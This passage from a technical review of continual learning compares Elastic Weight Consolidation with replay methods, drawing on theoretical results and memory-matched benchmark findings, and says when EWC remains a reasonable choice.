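These limits raise the question of whether any compact summary could replace the old data. Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, study an idealised learner that never forgets. After each task, it may keep its weights and any other information, such as the diagonal Fisher information that EWC keeps. Weights are acceptable for a task if they meet a criterion, such as an average loss below a limit. The learner is optimal if, for any sequence of tasks from a given class, its weights are always acceptable for every task so far.

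Each task rules out some settings of the weights, and the learner has to find one that remains. Knoblauch and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an optimal learner must have "perfect memory", meaning that it can reconstruct at least one setting from every group of equally good settings that the earlier tasks have not ruled out.

In the example with two solutions, w = 1 and w = −1 both solve task A. A learner that stores only the region around 1 has no record that −1 also works, and −1 may be the only solution to the next task. EWC's quadratic penalty describes a single region around the anchor, so for a sufficiently varied class of tasks, no λ or importance formula can guarantee that EWC never forgets.

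The theorem does not imply that EWC must fail on any particular sequence of tasks. It concerns acceptable weights, so it also does not require a learner to store all its old examples. In linear regression, for example, the anchor and a full curvature matrix describe the old squared-error loss exactly, apart from a constant, so a fixed-size summary is enough to reproduce joint training.

Knoblauch and colleagues argue that the need for perfect memory explains why replay usually beats penalties. Stored examples approximate the old data, whereas a penalty makes a strong assumption about where the acceptable regions for different tasks overlap. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the experiments, but a small replay buffer does not have perfect memory either, and the theorem does not rank methods with imperfect memory.

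They also prove that optimal continual learning is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The proof shows that the learner's problem is at least as hard as deciding whether two sets of acceptable weights overlap. It assumes that the tasks can produce every set of a certain kind, such as every polytope (a shape with flat sides).

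The NP-hardness result matters less for EWC. It concerns the worst case, and training an ordinary neural network on a single dataset is also NP-hard in the worst case, although gradient descent often works well. The paper's main example is also questionable. In it, a linear model must predict every data point to within a fixed error, so each task is a list of linear inequalities. Checking whether two such lists have a common solution is a linear programming problem, which can be solved in polynomial time.

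### Replay with the same memory

A fair comparison of EWC with replay has to count the memory each method uses. In the class-incremental experiments of van de Ven and colleagues, replay was far more accurate than EWC and used less memory. On split MNIST, replay's 100 stored images of each digit take about 0.8 MB, while EWC's anchor and one set of importance values take 3.8 MB. On split CIFAR-100, replay's 10,000 stored images take about 31 MB, while the EWC values for the trainable layers take about 50 MB.

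EWC and replay perform more similarly when the network is given the task's identity. De Lange and colleagues let replay methods store 4,500 images, chosen to match the extra memory used by EWC and similar methods. EWC averaged 42.4% on Tiny ImageNet, compared with 36% to 37% for two simple replay methods and 47.3% for iCaRL. Gradient Episodic Memory, which uses stored examples to block updates that would harm old tasks, reached 45.1%. With equal memory, whether replay beats EWC therefore depends on how the replay method uses its examples.

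*Layers Matter* (2026) finds that whether EWC or replay works better also depends on the network. It compares EWC on split CIFAR-100 with replay buffers of 500, 2,000 and 6,200 images. The largest buffer takes roughly as much storage as EWC needs for a small convolutional network. When that network was trained from scratch, every version of EWC beat replay at every buffer size, but on deeper ResNets replay won at every size. If one of these ResNets had as many weights as a standard ResNet-18, even the largest buffer would take only about a fifth of the storage that EWC needs.

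Replay is not necessarily slower than a weight penalty, either. In *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a study of radar signal classification, most replay methods and penalties took between 1.2 and 2 times as long as unprotected training. Replay methods needed about 35 MB in total. The penalties stored between three and six extra numbers per weight, but those that stored more did not score better.

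On CIFAR-100, with 50 classes in the first task and five further tasks, EWC-DR averaged 63.8% accuracy over all stages. The better of two versions of iCaRL, a replay method that stored 20 examples per old class, averaged 58.6%. This split favours methods that preserve a large first task, and iCaRL's stored images took at most about a fifteenth of the memory that EWC-DR's stored values need. The paper does not present EWC-DR as state of the art.

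For language models, replay may not need stored data. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning, a method that trains only small added matrices, and replay. Forgetting was lowest when training penalised changes in the model's output probabilities on replayed text, and this worked both with real data and with text the original model had generated. The paper does not test EWC, but its result weakens one argument for EWC, because a user without the original training data may still be able to use replay. However, generated text can repeat private material, so using it does not solve every privacy problem.

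### Where EWC is still a reasonable choice

EWC makes the most sense when the old data are unavailable, the model cannot generate a good substitute, and one network has to keep its abilities while it learns a few related tasks. The network should either receive the task's identity at test time or produce the same kind of output for every task. The manufacturing data fit this description, and both forms of EWC clearly outperformed unprotected training on them.

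Knowing the task also allows simpler solutions. On task-incremental split CIFAR-100, EWC scored 76.3%, while van de Ven and colleagues got 76.8% by dividing the same number of weights among separate networks, one for each task. EWC is more useful when separate networks are impractical, as with a large pretrained model, or when learning one task helps with others.

If the user can keep a few old examples, combining EWC with replay of those examples is worth trying. *Compact Memory for Continual Logistic Regression* (2025) notes that adding a weight penalty can reduce the memory that replay needs, although such combinations still fall short of joint training. On the small network in *Layers Matter*, a buffer of 500 images combined with EWC whose penalty strength varied by layer beat replay alone, even with 6,200 images. But in the diffusion experiments of Wang and colleagues, adding diagonal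 EWC to replay made the generated images worse, so the combination needs testing against replay alone.
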